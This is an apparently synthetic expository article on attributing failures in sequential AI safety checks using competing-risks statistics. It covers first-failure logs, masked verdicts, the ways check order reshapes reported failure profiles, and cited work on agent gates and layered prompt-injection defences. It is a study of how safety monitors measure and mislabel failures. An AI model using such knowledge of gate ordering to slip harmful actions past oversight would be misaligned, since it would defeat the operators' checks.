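# Failure attribution in sequential AI safety checks as a competing risks problem

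## Sequential checks, first-failure records and competing risks

Failure attribution in sequential safety checks is the problem of working out how often AI systems fail each of several tests when the tests run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Developers use such sequences to grade models in evaluations and to block harmful actions during deployment. An item that fails an early test isn't given the later ones, so the records omit any other faults it had. Statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, mostly in medicine, under the name competing risks. There seems to be no established literature that applies competing risks by that name to AI safety checks, although recent papers describe many such sequences.

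An airline might use an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) for customer service. Whenever the agent proposes an action, such as cancelling a booking, a pipeline runs up to three checks before the action is carried out. Check A applies a fixed rule to test whether the arguments are well formed and whether the agent may use the tool. Check B compares the action with the airline's written policy, for example on which fares are refundable. Check C uses a second language model to judge whether the action would harm anyone. Each check runs only if the proposal has passed the earlier ones, so if a proposal fails A, the pipeline rejects it, logs "failed A" and never runs B or C.

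A check here is any test that an item passes or fails. An item is anything that goes through the sequence of checks, such as a proposed action, an answer, a transcript or a whole model. A gate is a check that stops an item that fails it. A first-failure record is a log that keeps, for each item, only the first check it failed in the order the checks were run.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built similar checks for the simulated airline in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Their gates are short pieces of code that read the proposed tool call and the current database. The gates run in order, and the first one to reject the call blocks it and returns its reason to the agent in place of the tool's result. The item here is the single call rather than the whole conversation, since the agent may revise its plan and try again, so one run can include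 several rejections. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, four gates produced 132 rejections across 83 of 250 runs.

### Why pipelines stop early

The most obvious reason to stop at the first failed check is to save money. *VReAct* (2026), a design for verifying the work of agents, orders its checks from cheap to expensive. Eleven coded gates examine the agent's plan and seven examine its answer, and the system pays for a judge model only when the gates' results are inconclusive. Extra checks also keep the customer waiting. And once one failed gate is sufficient reason to block an action, a second reason doesn't change what the system should do next.

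Letting a doubtful item continue can also do damage. The airline tools that Reddy and colleagues studied carry out any well-formed call, even one that policy forbids, and return no error. Of the failures they observed with gpt-4o-mini, 78% were silent, meaning that the database was wrong but nothing in the transcript showed it. If a gate had only recorded a forbidden cancellation and let the call through, the booking would still have been cancelled.

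An early failure can leave a later check with nothing to test. In *AgentSWE* (2026), an evaluation in which coding agents build other agents, a built agent that crashes may leave no output file to grade. The evaluators count the missing file once, as part of the earlier failure. The later stage still matters, since 33 of the 113 executions that reached grading triggered at least one rule that caps the score.

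A sequential pipeline does not have to record only the first failure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several settings of the same verification gate. In one, the gate records the failure and lets the action proceed unchanged. In the strictest, the agent gets up to two attempts at a correction before the gate blocks the action and ends the episode. The gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives the agent a list of the violations and failed questions it has established, so that the agent can repair all of them. A designer can therefore stop an item and still keep more than one reason. Many designers keep only one because they build the pipeline to make a decision and treat the log as a by-product.

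First-failure records are then reused as a failure profile, the reported distribution of failures over checks. A team with limited time will naturally start with the check that has the most failures. Reddy and colleagues list rejections for five candidate gates: 161 for ineligible cancellations, 90 for changing a record the agent had not read, 42 for baggage, 18 for basic-economy fares and 9 for passenger counts. They collected these figures to audit how often each gate was right, but the figures look like a ranking of what the agent does wrong.

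The ranking is shaky because the two gates overlap. The cancellation gate covers only cancellations, while the read-first gate covers any change to a record. An agent that cancels an ineligible booking without looking it up breaks both rules, but the rejection is recorded under whichever gate runs first. It is impossible to tell from the tally how many of the 161 or the 90 rejections are of this kind.

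### A flowchart for AI incidents

Early exits turn up well outside engineering. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a procedure for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. The item is now an incident, and human assessors take it through eight criteria that form a flowchart:

1. If AI was not a causal factor, discard the incident.
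2. If the AI system is out of scope, discard it.
3. If the incident involves expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the escape of a dangerous model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over its system, escalate at once.
4. If it belongs to a pattern of related incidents, assess their harm together.
5. If harm in a recognised category reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale, escalate.
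6. If containing its spread across borders needs international coordination, escalate.
7. If irreversible harm has consequences for other countries that need coordination, escalate.
8. If it was a near miss that exposes a danger elsewhere, issue an alert; otherwise discard it.

An incident can exit the checks by being escalated or dismissed. Either way, it leaves with one label and the remaining criteria go unexamined. The early exit at the third criterion is deliberate. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the window for intervening is short and that no single actor can see the whole path from risk to harm.

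Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten documented incidents. Five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. One of the discarded incidents was the Israeli military's reported use of the AI systems Lavender and The Gospel to select targets in Gaza. The framework itself proposes no excluded domains, but the test applied a military exclusion like the one in the EU AI Act, so the incident was discarded at criterion 2. Gomez and colleagues estimate that without the exclusion it would have scored 5 for severity and met several conditions for immediate escalation, which would make it the most serious case in the set.

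None of the ten incidents, in its basic version, left the flowchart at criterion 3. Someone counting exits would conclude that no incident met that criterion, but one apparently did and had already exited at an earlier step. Gomez and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a "refer out" route for such cases, or at least a record of them. Some of their own notes already cover criteria beyond the first exit. For example, they record that a Russian influence campaign exited at the severity threshold, and add that criteria 6 and 7 also supported escalation, which a strict first-failure record would have omitted.

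### Patients and items

A competing risk is an event that rules out the event under study (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016, *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*). In a study of how often heart disease kills, for example, death from cancer is a competing risk. Researchers cannot observe whether the patients who died of cancer would later have died of heart disease.

Censoring, a related idea, means that observation ends before the event is seen, so we know only that it has not been observed so far. The standard example is a patient who is still alive when the study closes. A longer study might have recorded that patient's heart attack, but it could not record one in a patient who had already died of cancer.

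*Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a study of fragility fractures, describes the first event as acting like a censoring event for all the others. But Austin and colleagues warn against treating competing deaths as ordinary censoring. The usual methods assume that censored patients had the same future risk as those who remained in the study, yet someone who died of cancer may well have been frailer in other ways. These methods also estimate the risk in a world where nobody dies of other causes. Among heart-failure patients in Ontario, they put the five-year risk of cardiovascular death at 43.0%, compared with 36.8% when Austin and colleagues counted other deaths as competing events.

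Competing risks analysis maps fairly directly onto safety checks. The patient corresponds to the item, the cause of death to the check that stops the item, time to position in the sequence, and surviving the study to passing every check. An earlier failure masks a later one when it keeps anyone from observing the later one.

The masked quantity is the would-fail verdict, which is whether an item would fail a given check if someone ran that check on it. In the airline pipeline, every item has three such verdicts, but the pipeline produces only as many as it needs to reach a decision.

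Some notation from survival analysis makes this precise. Del Sole, Lijoi and Prünster (2026), in *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks*, describe an approach that gives each individual one latent failure time per cause, of which the researcher observes only the smallest:

T = min(Y₁, …, Y_D)

together with the cause it belongs to. For the three-check pipeline, let Y_A be 1 if the item would fail A and infinity if it would pass. Likewise Y_B is 2 or infinity, and Y_C is 3 or infinity. A badly formatted proposal that is also harmful, but within policy, has the times (1, ∞, 3). The log shows a failure of A at step 1, and the 3 disappears.

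Latent times have critics in medicine, since the approach supposes that every patient would eventually suffer every event. Del Sole and colleagues report this objection, and also a more stubborn problem: first events alone do not determine how each latent time is distributed unless the analyst assumes something about how the times depend on one another. The first complaint has less force for safety checks. An item need not fail everything, and its would-fail verdicts are often facts that somebody could go and establish. A rejected proposal usually still sits in storage, and an engineer can run B and C on it tomorrow. (This works if the later check needs only the proposal and its context. It does not work if the check needs the consequences of an action that never took place.)

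In the medical setting, all the risks act at once. A sixty-year-old patient may die of heart disease, of cancer or in an accident, so a record needs both the time and the cause of death. In a fixed sequence, each step has only one check. Only B can stop an item at step 2 of the airline pipeline, so recording either the step or the check is enough to identify both. This also means that nobody can compare B and C at the same step without changing the order. If C stops few items, that may be because few items are harmful, or because C runs last and receives only what A and B have let through.

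### A thousand proposed actions

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and someone runs all three checks on each one, which is unusual. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Checks the item would fail | Items |
|---|---:|
| A only | 60 |
| B only | 50 |
| C only | 40 |
| A and B | 60 |
| A and C | 40 |
| B and C | 30 |
| A, B and C | 20 |
| None | 700 |

Of the 1,000 actions, 300 would fail at least one check, and 150 of those would fail more than one. The real pipeline runs the checks in the order A, B, C. Check A stops 180 actions, of which 60 fail only A and 120 would also fail another check. Check B receives the other 820 and stops 80, of which 50 fail only B and 30 would also fail C. Check C receives 740 and stops 40. The remaining 700 actions go ahead.

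| Check | Logged as first failure | Would fail if every item took the check | Masked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 130 | 90 |
| Total | 300 | 470 | 170 |

(The middle column adds up to more than 300 because an item that fails two checks appears in it twice.)

The pipeline stopped every action that would fail any of its checks, so if the checks are right, it worked perfectly as protection. But its log understates how many proposals were harmful. Of the 1,000 proposals, 130 would fail the harm check, not very far behind the 180 for A. The log attributes only 40 to harm, because the other 90 failed an earlier check and were recorded under that one. A manager who saw format and permission errors outnumber harmful proposals by four and a half to one in the log might reasonably give harm the lowest priority. Running the checks in a different order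 would have produced a different log of the same proposals.

The log shows that 300 items were stopped and 700 passed. Because A runs first and checks every item, the log also shows A's full total of 180. It does not show the 160, the 130, or the count of 60 items that fail only A. Those 60 would get through if someone fixed every format and permission error and changed nothing else.

An engineer can obtain the missing figures by running the later checks on items that the pipeline has already stopped, which takes computing time and may cause some delay. Alternatively, an analyst can make an assumption about how failures are related, which requires no extra checks but can't be confirmed from the log. The question is which figures a first-failure record supplies by itself, and what each of the others requires.

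## Five failure rates for the same check

In the example of 1,000 proposed actions, an analyst could truthfully give check B a failure rate of 5.0%, 8.0%, 9.8%, 16.0% or 26.7%. The figures differ in which failures they count and which items they divide by. The analyst can calculate three of them from the log, but the other two depend on verdicts that the pipeline never produced.

Let N be the number of items that enter the pipeline. For each check j, let n_j be the number of items that reach it, d_j the number logged as failing it, w_j the number that would fail it if every item took it, and s_j the number that would fail it and no other check. For check B, n_B = 820, d_B = 80, w_B = 160 and s_B = 50.

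| Rate | Formula | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of logged failures | d_j / (d_A + d_B + d_C) | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Recorded rate | d_j / N | 18.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Conditional rate | d_j / n_j | 18.0% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Underlying rate | w_j / N | 18.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| Sole-failure rate | s_j / N | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Some of these rates are equal for the first and last checks. Nothing runs before A, so its recorded, conditional and underlying rates are all 18.0%. An item recorded as failing C has already passed A and B, so C's recorded rate is also its sole-failure rate. Only B has five different rates.

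### What each rate is good for

The share of logged failures describes how the 300 rejections divide among the checks. It would help a team staffing its review queues, since about 27 of every 100 stopped proposals will need someone who knows the airline's policy. But it doesn't measure how often the agent fails, because an agent with 8 failures of B among 30 rejections per thousand proposals has the same 26.7% share with a tenth as many failures.

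The recorded rate divides the same 80 items by everything that entered. If the agent and the order of checks stay the same, about 8 in every 100 proposals will stop at B. The rate is therefore useful for predicting how often the agent will be refused on policy grounds, but it is a poor basis for comparing two agents. *Cancer outcomes research*, a review of ways to measure the burden of cancer, describes the same problem in medicine. If two groups of patients face the same danger from cancer, the group in more danger from everything else will have the lower recorded probability of dying of cancer. Similarly, an agent can lower its recorded rate for B by making more format errors.

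The conditional rate is the better figure for budgeting. If each run of B cost money, paying for 820 runs would yield 80 rejections, or roughly one for every ten runs. But applying that rate to proposals that B never examined is a mistake. Multiplying 9.8% by all 1,000 proposals gives 98 policy violations, when there are 160.

A developer who wants to know how often the agent proposes something against policy, whatever else is wrong with the proposal, needs the underlying rate. This is also the natural rate for comparing agents or choosing what to train against. Underlying rates do not add up to the total failure rate. The rates for A, B and C sum to 47%, but only 30% of proposals fail any check. B's 16% is also not the share of proposals that would newly go ahead if someone switched B off. Of the 160 violations, 110 would still fail A or C, and 50 would go ahead.

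Those 50 make up the sole-failure rate, which is the right measure of what B adds to the other two checks. They are also the proposals that would newly pass if the agent stopped breaking policy and otherwise behaved as before. But the sole-failure rate can greatly understate how serious a problem is, because overlap between checks shrinks it. Two identical checks would each have a sole-failure rate of zero, and a manager who removed both on that evidence would lose all the protection they gave. In the example, B and C have sole-failure rates of 5.0% and 4.0%, but switching both off would let through 120 bad proposals rather than 90, since 30 proposals fail both B and C and pass A.

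### The product rule

The recorded and conditional rates are tied together by arithmetic. Write r_j for the recorded rate and h_j for the conditional rate at step j. Then

r_j = d_j / N = (d_j / n_j) × (n_j / N) = h_j × (n_j / N)

The last factor is the proportion of items that get as far as step j. Each check passes on everything it doesn't stop, so n_j equals n_(j−1) × (1 − h_(j−1)). Applying this repeatedly, back to the first step, where all N items are present, gives

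r_j = h_j × (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(j−1))

In words, the recorded rate at a step is the conditional rate there, multiplied by the chance of passing every earlier check. For the airline pipeline:

| Outcome | Calculation | Result | Items |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stopped at A | 180/1,000 | 0.18 | 180 |
| Stopped at B | 80/820 × 0.82 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Stopped at C | 40/740 × 0.82 × 740/820 | 0.04 | 40 |
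| Passed all three | 0.82 × 740/820 × 700/740 | 0.70 | 700 |

Nothing in the derivation depends on how failures of the different checks are related, so the rule holds for any log of this kind.

Medical statisticians use the same rule with dates in place of steps. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) multiplies the probability of having escaped every type of event so far by the conditional probability of the event being studied. Its introductory example has 100 breast cancer patients, of whom 5 die at the end of the first year and 10 in the second. The probability of dying in the second year is 95/100 × 10/95, or 10%. With several causes of death, the first factor is the probability of having survived all of them, just as an item has to pass every earlier check to reach B.

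The recorded rate for a check therefore depends on the checks before it. *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, by Andersen and colleagues, makes the same observation about causes of death. Suppose A became stricter and stopped 36% of proposals instead of 18%, while B still stopped 9.8% of those that reached it. B's recorded rate would fall from 8.0% to 6.2%, and a reader of the log might wrongly conclude that the agent was following policy better.

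### Crude and net

*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) distinguishes net probabilities, which describe hypothetical conditions in which only one risk exists, from crude probabilities, which describe dying of one cause while all the others are present. In these terms, the underlying rate is a net probability of failure and the recorded rate is a crude one.

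Birnbaum (1979), in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, describes net probabilities as "potential" and crude ones as "observable", and gives an example in which the two differ widely. Patients in a study may develop a medical condition or drop out first. If nobody dropped out, every patient would develop the condition before the study ended, so the net probability is 100%. But two thirds of the patients would drop out before developing it, so the researchers would see the condition in only a third, which is the crude probability.

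Crude probability is also called cumulative incidence, a name Andersen and colleagues consider rather unfortunate because it sounds like a sum of hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among those still at risk. The conditional rate is the equivalent for a sequence of steps, and is usually called the cause-specific hazard. Koller and colleagues (2012) explain in *Competing risks and the clinical community* that patients who have failed from any cause leave the group at risk. In the same way, the 180 items stopped at A leave the denominator for B.

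According to Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006), earlier writers called the cause-specific hazard the crude hazard rate, so a "crude" figure for check B could be either 8.0% or 9.8%. Lindqvist also defines the overall probability that a unit's failure is of a given type. For machine parts that all break eventually, this probability is both the recorded rate and the share of logged failures. In a safety pipeline, the two differ because most items never fail.

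The sole-failure rate has no obvious counterpart in this vocabulary, because the latent-time model has every patient eventually suffer every event.

Net and crude probabilities suit different purposes. SEER's *Determining the Appropriate Cancer Survival Measure for a Specific Analysis*, guidance from the cancer statistics programme of the US National Cancer Institute, recommends net survival for tracking progress against cancer over time, because changes in other causes of death do not affect it. The crude probability measures the deaths that actually occur in a group of patients. An airline would similarly use net rates to compare policy compliance across versions of its agent, and crude rates to forecast failures in its pipeline next month.

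### Earlier failures as censoring

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to estimate the proportion of a group that remains free of an event when observation of some members ends early. The analyst calculates, at each time an event occurs, the fraction of those still under observation who do not experience it, then multiplies these fractions together.

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) illustrated the method with two batches of items on test. The first batch had 100 items, of which 30 survived one year and 15 survived two. The second had 1,000 items, of which 250 survived one year, when the test ended. Across both batches, one-year survival was 280/1,100, or 25.5%. Half of the one-year survivors in the first batch lasted another year, so the estimate for two-year survival is about 12.7%. Losing the 250 items after one year does not bias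 this estimate, because they left only when their test ended and the 30 survivors in the first batch can represent them.

That substitution relies on the assumption that Austin and colleagues warned about, and that Kaplan and Meier had already said "deserves careful scrutiny". Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, consider the assumption generally safe when follow-up stops only because the study ends, but they advise the same caution about people who drop out as about competing events. For example, if the sickest patients are the most likely to drop out, the method makes survival look better than it is.

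Suppose an analyst applies the method to check B and treats the 180 items stopped at A as censored, because nobody saw how B would have judged them. Those items leave before step 2. Of the 820 that remain, 740 pass, so the estimated failure rate is 1 − 740/820, or 9.8%. This is the conditional rate, because B can stop items at only one step and the product therefore has a single factor. But the analyst would present it as the underlying rate, which is the rate at which items would fail B if A did not exist.

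Splitting the underlying rate in two shows what has gone wrong:

P(fail B) = P(fail A) × P(fail B | fail A) + P(pass A) × P(fail B | pass A)

The vertical bar means "given". In the example, 80 of the 180 proposals that fail A would also fail B (44.4%), compared with 80 of the 820 that pass A (9.8%). The sum is therefore 0.18 × 0.444 + 0.82 × 0.098, or 0.16. The log contains no information about the 44.4%. Censoring uses 9.8% in its place, which assumes that the proposals A rejects would fail B at the same rate as those it passes. Under that assumption, about 18 of the 180 rejected proposals would fail B, but in the example 80 would.

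The shortcut gives the right answer only if failing A and failing B are independent. Lindqvist states the general result that the net rate equals the cause-specific hazard when the latent failure times are independent. For C, failure would have to be unrelated to passing both A and B. Censoring puts C's rate at 5.4%, but the true rate is 13.0%.

The independence assumption is often doubtful in medicine. SEER gives the example of smoking, which raises the risk of dying from both lung cancer and heart disease. Similarly, an agent that misreads a customer's request might both call the wrong tool and offer a refund that the fare doesn't allow. Tsiatis proved that the assumption can't be tested from the log.

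### Why medicine finds an overestimate

In medicine, censoring competing events usually makes a risk look too high, as it did for the heart-failure patients in Ontario. Putter and colleagues show this with 329 men in the Amsterdam Cohort Studies on HIV. They studied which came first, a diagnosis of AIDS or the appearance of a more dangerous form of the virus. When they censored each event in turn to estimate the other, the probabilities after 13 years were 0.567 and 0.496. These sum to more than one, which is impossible if only one event can come first. The airline pipeline's conditional rates have a milder version of this problem. The three rates sum to 33.2%, although the pipeline stops only 30.0% of proposals.

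*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the usual explanation, which is that the Kaplan–Meier method counts patients who have had a competing event as still at risk. The guide discusses modelling competing risks explicitly when competing events are at least as common as the event of interest, and for check B they are more than twice as common.

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, derive the size of the error. An analyst who ignores competing events gets a higher probability that an event happens by a given time than the probability that it actually happens first by then. They prove that the difference, divided by the higher probability, equals the probability that something else happened first among people who would have had the event by that time.

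Check B illustrates the theorem. Its underlying rate is 16.0% and its recorded rate is 8.0%, so the relative difference is 50%, the same as the masked share of its failures. For check C, both are 69%.

To test the result, Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 25 datasets of 30,000 people, each at risk of two competing events. They fitted a standard regression model and three neural networks, all of which account for competing risks, then refitted each with the competing event relabelled as censoring. The risk estimates rose by about as much as the theorem predicts, though the match was noisier at earlier times. The neural networks did not remove the bias, even though they are more flexible than the regression model.

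The theorem assumes that censoring the competing events yields the net probability. Check B is a counterexample, because censoring gives 9.8% when the net probability is 16.0%. The simulations could not have exposed this gap, because Jeanselme and colleagues calculated the theoretical error by treating the two event times as independent given a person's characteristics. Their conclusion that censoring overstates the risk of what actually happens still applies to a log of checks, because the conditional rate divides the same failures by fewer items and so can't be lower than the recorded rate.

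They also studied 4,434 patients from the Framingham Heart Study, with cardiovascular disease as the event of interest and death from other causes as the competing risk. They applied US guidance that recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs above a 10% ten-year risk. Among patients over 40, accounting for competing risks spared 1.8% unnecessary treatment but left another 0.2% untreated who were at risk. The predictions themselves improved only slightly. For their best model, the Brier score, which measures the gap between predicted risks and actual outcomes, was 0.077 at ten years whether or not the model accounted for competing risks.

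The estimate is too high in medicine and too low in a safety log because doctors and developers need different probabilities. A doctor considering a preventive drug wants to know whether the patient will actually develop heart disease, and a patient who dies of something else first will not. The doctor therefore needs the crude probability. For check B that is 8.0%, so 9.8% is too high. A developer who wants to know how often the agent breaks policy needs the net probability, which is 16.0%, so 9.8% is too low.

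The 9.8% is too low because proposals that fail A are more likely than others to fail B (positive dependence). If none of A's 180 rejects would have failed B, B's underlying rate would be 8.0%, and 9.8% would be too high for both purposes. The recorded rate, by contrast, can never exceed the underlying rate, because every proposal logged under B fails B.

Jeanselme and colleagues were mainly concerned with fairness. Their theorem implies that the error from ignoring competing risks is larger for groups in which competing events are more common, and in the Framingham data the resulting extra overtreatment was 3.5 times as large for men as for women. A safety log can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the airline's agent works in two languages and breaks policy in 16% of its proposals in each. Failures of A mask a quarter of those violations in the first language and half in the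 second. The recorded rates for B would be 12% and 8%, so the agent would seem to follow policy better in the second language, where more of its violations also fail A.

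## How the order of checks changes the reported failure profile

The airline could run its three checks in six different orders, and the same 700 of the 1,000 proposals would go ahead each time, because a proposal must pass all three. The order affects only the label on each of the 300 stopped proposals. If a proposal fails both A and C, the log lists it under whichever ran earlier.

This result depends on a few conditions. The checks must not alter the item, because that would change what later checks evaluate. Every failure must also have the same consequence. In the incident flowchart of Gomez and colleagues, the consequences differ, so assessors who looked at severity before scope would have escalated the targeting case that the military exclusion discarded. Finally, the result applies to single items, not whole conversations. With the gates of Reddy and colleagues, a different order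 would block the same call but might give the agent a different reason, which might lead it to propose something else.

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same item across runs. The chance of passing all three checks is still the same in every order, as long as the judge's verdict doesn't depend on when it runs.

With those conditions met, the six possible logs of the same 1,000 proposals are:

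| Order of checks | Logged under A | Logged under B | Logged under C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | 180 | 80 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 180 | 50 | 70 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 160 | 80 |
| C, A, B | 120 | 50 | 130 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 110 | 130 |

Every row adds up to 300, and in every row the check that ran first has the most failures. An engineer could therefore make any of the three failure types look like the agent's main problem by reordering the checks, without changing the agent. Harm accounts for 13% of logged failures when C runs last and 43% when C runs first.

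### How far a recorded rate can move

A simple rule sets the limits. Take any check j, and let S be the set of checks that run before it. The log puts an item under j if the item fails j and passes everything in S, so the recorded rate is

r_j(S) = P(fail j and pass every check in S)

If j runs first, S is empty and the recorded rate equals the underlying rate. If j runs last, S contains all the other checks, and the recorded rate equals the sole-failure rate. Adding a check to S can remove items from j's count but can never add any, so every position in between gives a rate between those two:

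sole-failure rate ≤ recorded rate ≤ underlying rate

The width of check j's range is the share of items that fail both j and at least one other check. Check A can log from 60 to 180 failures depending on its position, and the difference of 120 is the number of proposals that fail A and also fail B, C or both. The range is 50 to 160 for B and 40 to 130 for C. If a check's failures never overlap with those of the others, its logged failure rate equals its underlying rate wherever it runs.

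The formula also shows that a check's recorded rate depends on which checks run before it, but not on their order. C logs 40 failures whether the order is A, B, C or B, A, C. With k checks, each one therefore has at most 2^(k−1) possible recorded rates. For example, *VReAct*'s eleven gates for an agent's plan could run in about 40 million orders, but each gate would have at most 1,024 possible recorded rates.

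The checks stop the same total number of items in every order, so the rule also applies to shares of logged failures. A's share ranges from 20% to 60%.

The first check logs its full underlying count, while the second logs its own count minus the proposals that fail both. Swapping the two therefore changes which of them leads if this overlap is larger than the gap between their underlying counts. The overlap is 80 and the gap 20 for A and B, 60 and 50 for A and C, and 50 and 30 for B and C, so the first check leads in all six rows. If only ten proposals failed A, for example, A would not lead even when it ran first.

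Researchers who build layered defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) often measure one end of this range or the other. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reviewed 19 such defences and found that, for 16 of them, researchers measured each layer's contribution by removing the layer or testing it alone. For simple gates that only block, testing a layer alone gives its underlying rate, and removing it gives its sole-failure rate. Both measures are legitimate, but a paper that tests layers alone will make them look more valuable than a paper that removes them.

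More complicated designs fit this rule less well. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their own gateway, BARBICAN, which forwards only borderline prompts to a neural classifier. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what happened to the prompts it would have judged. When they kept the routing the same and fixed the classifier's verdict at a constant, they found that its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier barely changed the results, because the earlier layers left so few decisions for it to make.

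### Half of all failures in two categories

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure how language models fail at mathematics, and found that the answer depended heavily on the order of the tests. Twelve models solved problems from a public benchmark in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 graded records, including 1,546 failures. A single model, Claude Sonnet 5, inspected every answer. For each of three kinds of failure, it either quoted evidence from the answer or wrote "none":

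- Compositional Collapse, where the model notices a required part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it.
- Reasoning Drift, where the early steps are correct but a later error spreads through the rest.
- Format Instability, where the answer breaks a required structure.

The inspector filled in the three fields independently, so one answer could have evidence for more than one category. A program then tested the categories in a fixed order, starting with Collapse, and assigned the first that matched. Failures with no evidence for any of the three went into a fourth category, Mismodeling.

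Unlike the airline pipeline, this procedure produced every verdict before discarding all but one. Beesetty could therefore try other orders without running anything again.

In the original order, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models. But 775 failures, or 50.1%, had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for only Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty tested Drift first, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Mismodeling is assigned only to failures left over from the other checks, so only six orders matter. Across the six, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%, and each was the most common failure in three orders.

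These figures fit the range rule closely. Collapse's range is 50.0 percentage points wide, so half of all failures should have evidence for Collapse and at least one other category. Slightly more failures, 50.1%, have evidence for two or more categories of any kind, and the rounded percentages imply that the difference is two failures that combine Drift with Format Instability. Format Instability ranged from 0.0% to 0.9%. This matches the 14 of 1,546 failures (0.9%) with an overlap other than Collapse and Drift alone, all of which must include Format Instability.

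The rule also holds for Claude Sonnet 5, the only model whose leading failure category stayed the same. Collapse made up 62.5% of its failures when tested first and 51.6% when tested after Drift. This 10.9-point difference matches the percentage of its failures that had evidence for more than one category.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how misleading a single order of checks can be. The inspector found evidence of Drift in 77.4% of the model's failures and of Collapse in 50.0%, but the original classifier identified Collapse as the main problem.

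Four of the models answered fewer than 10% of the problems correctly and produced almost half of the failures. Without them, 38.7% of failures still had evidence for more than one category. Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse dominates and instead reported the share of each model's failures with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order of the checks. That share ranged from 50.0% to 90.2%.

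### Whether the inspector was right

The accuracy of even that figure depends on how well the inspector judged the answers. Beesetty asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the answers and measured their agreement with the inspector using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.932 for whether an answer was correct, but only 0.093, little better than chance, for whether a wrong answer showed Collapse.

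To test whether the category was too vague for anybody to apply consistently, a second native speaker of each language re-rated the 142 answers that the first had judged wrong. The second group marked 21 of them "Unclear". On the other 121, the two groups agreed with each other at 0.659, while neither agreed with the inspector above 0.094. So people could apply the category fairly consistently when they had the same definition and example.

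Beesetty then gave the same model the human reviewers' instructions. These defined Collapse more narrowly, included an example and asked a single yes-or-no question, whereas the original prompt had asked for evidence of every kind of failure. On the 106 answers where the model and both groups of humans gave a definite verdict, the model's agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the prompt, although Beesetty can't say which difference in wording mattered most.

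Errors in the benchmark caused part of the gap between the original inspector and the first group of reviewers. The inspector found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the reviewers did, but only 1.17 times as often once Beesetty left out one round of two problems. The Bengali and Chinese versions of those problems were missing a clause that the reference answer depended on, so the inspector recorded a failure of reasoning for many models that had correctly solved the problem as written.

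The range from 26.4% to 76.4% is based on the inspector's original evidence. A prompt that finds Collapse less often would probably reduce the overlap and narrow the range, but Beesetty did not repeat the comparison of the six orders with the new prompt.

The study is also narrow. Its problems came from only eight distinct structures, all in school mathematics, and it tested a single taxonomy, which Beesetty had devised. It did not examine safety directly. The range rule still applies to safety checks because it is arithmetic, but there is no particular reason to expect half of all safety failures to overlap.

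Overlap was even greater in a study of agents that call tools. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish-language models at six levels of numerical precision, since storing a model's numbers less precisely lets it run on cheaper hardware. A program labelled each failure on the arithmetic tasks with the first rule that matched, checking for a wrong final answer, then a malformed message, then missing or misplaced tool calls, which Prejzner labels "fixation".

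One of the models, PLLuM, had 140 failures, only 39 of which matched a single rule. Reversing the order would relabel the other 101 (72%), because the first and last matching rules differ whenever more than one matches. Prejzner's counts imply that arithmetic errors would fall from 130 to 35 and fixation would rise from 4 to 100. Prejzner therefore described PLLuM's failures using counts of every tag rather than the single labels.

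### Comparing two models

Comparisons between models can be misleading even when the checks run in the same order for every model, because the distortion caused by the order depends on how often each model fails the earlier checks.

Suppose two models each break the airline's policy in 20% of their proposals, and failing A makes a proposal neither more nor less likely to fail B. The first model fails A 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. For every 1,000 proposals:

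| | First model | Second model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stopped at A | 100 | 500 |
| Reach B | 900 | 500 |
| Logged under B | 180 | 100 |
| Would be logged under B if B ran first | 200 | 200 |

The two models break policy at the same rate, but in the log the second appears to do so little more than half as often as the first. The second could break policy in 35% of its proposals and still log fewer policy failures than the first (175 against 180). Shares of logged failures exaggerate the difference further, because policy failures make up 64% of the first model's failures and 17% of the second's.

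The conditional rate is correct here, at 20% for both models, but only because the example makes the checks independent.

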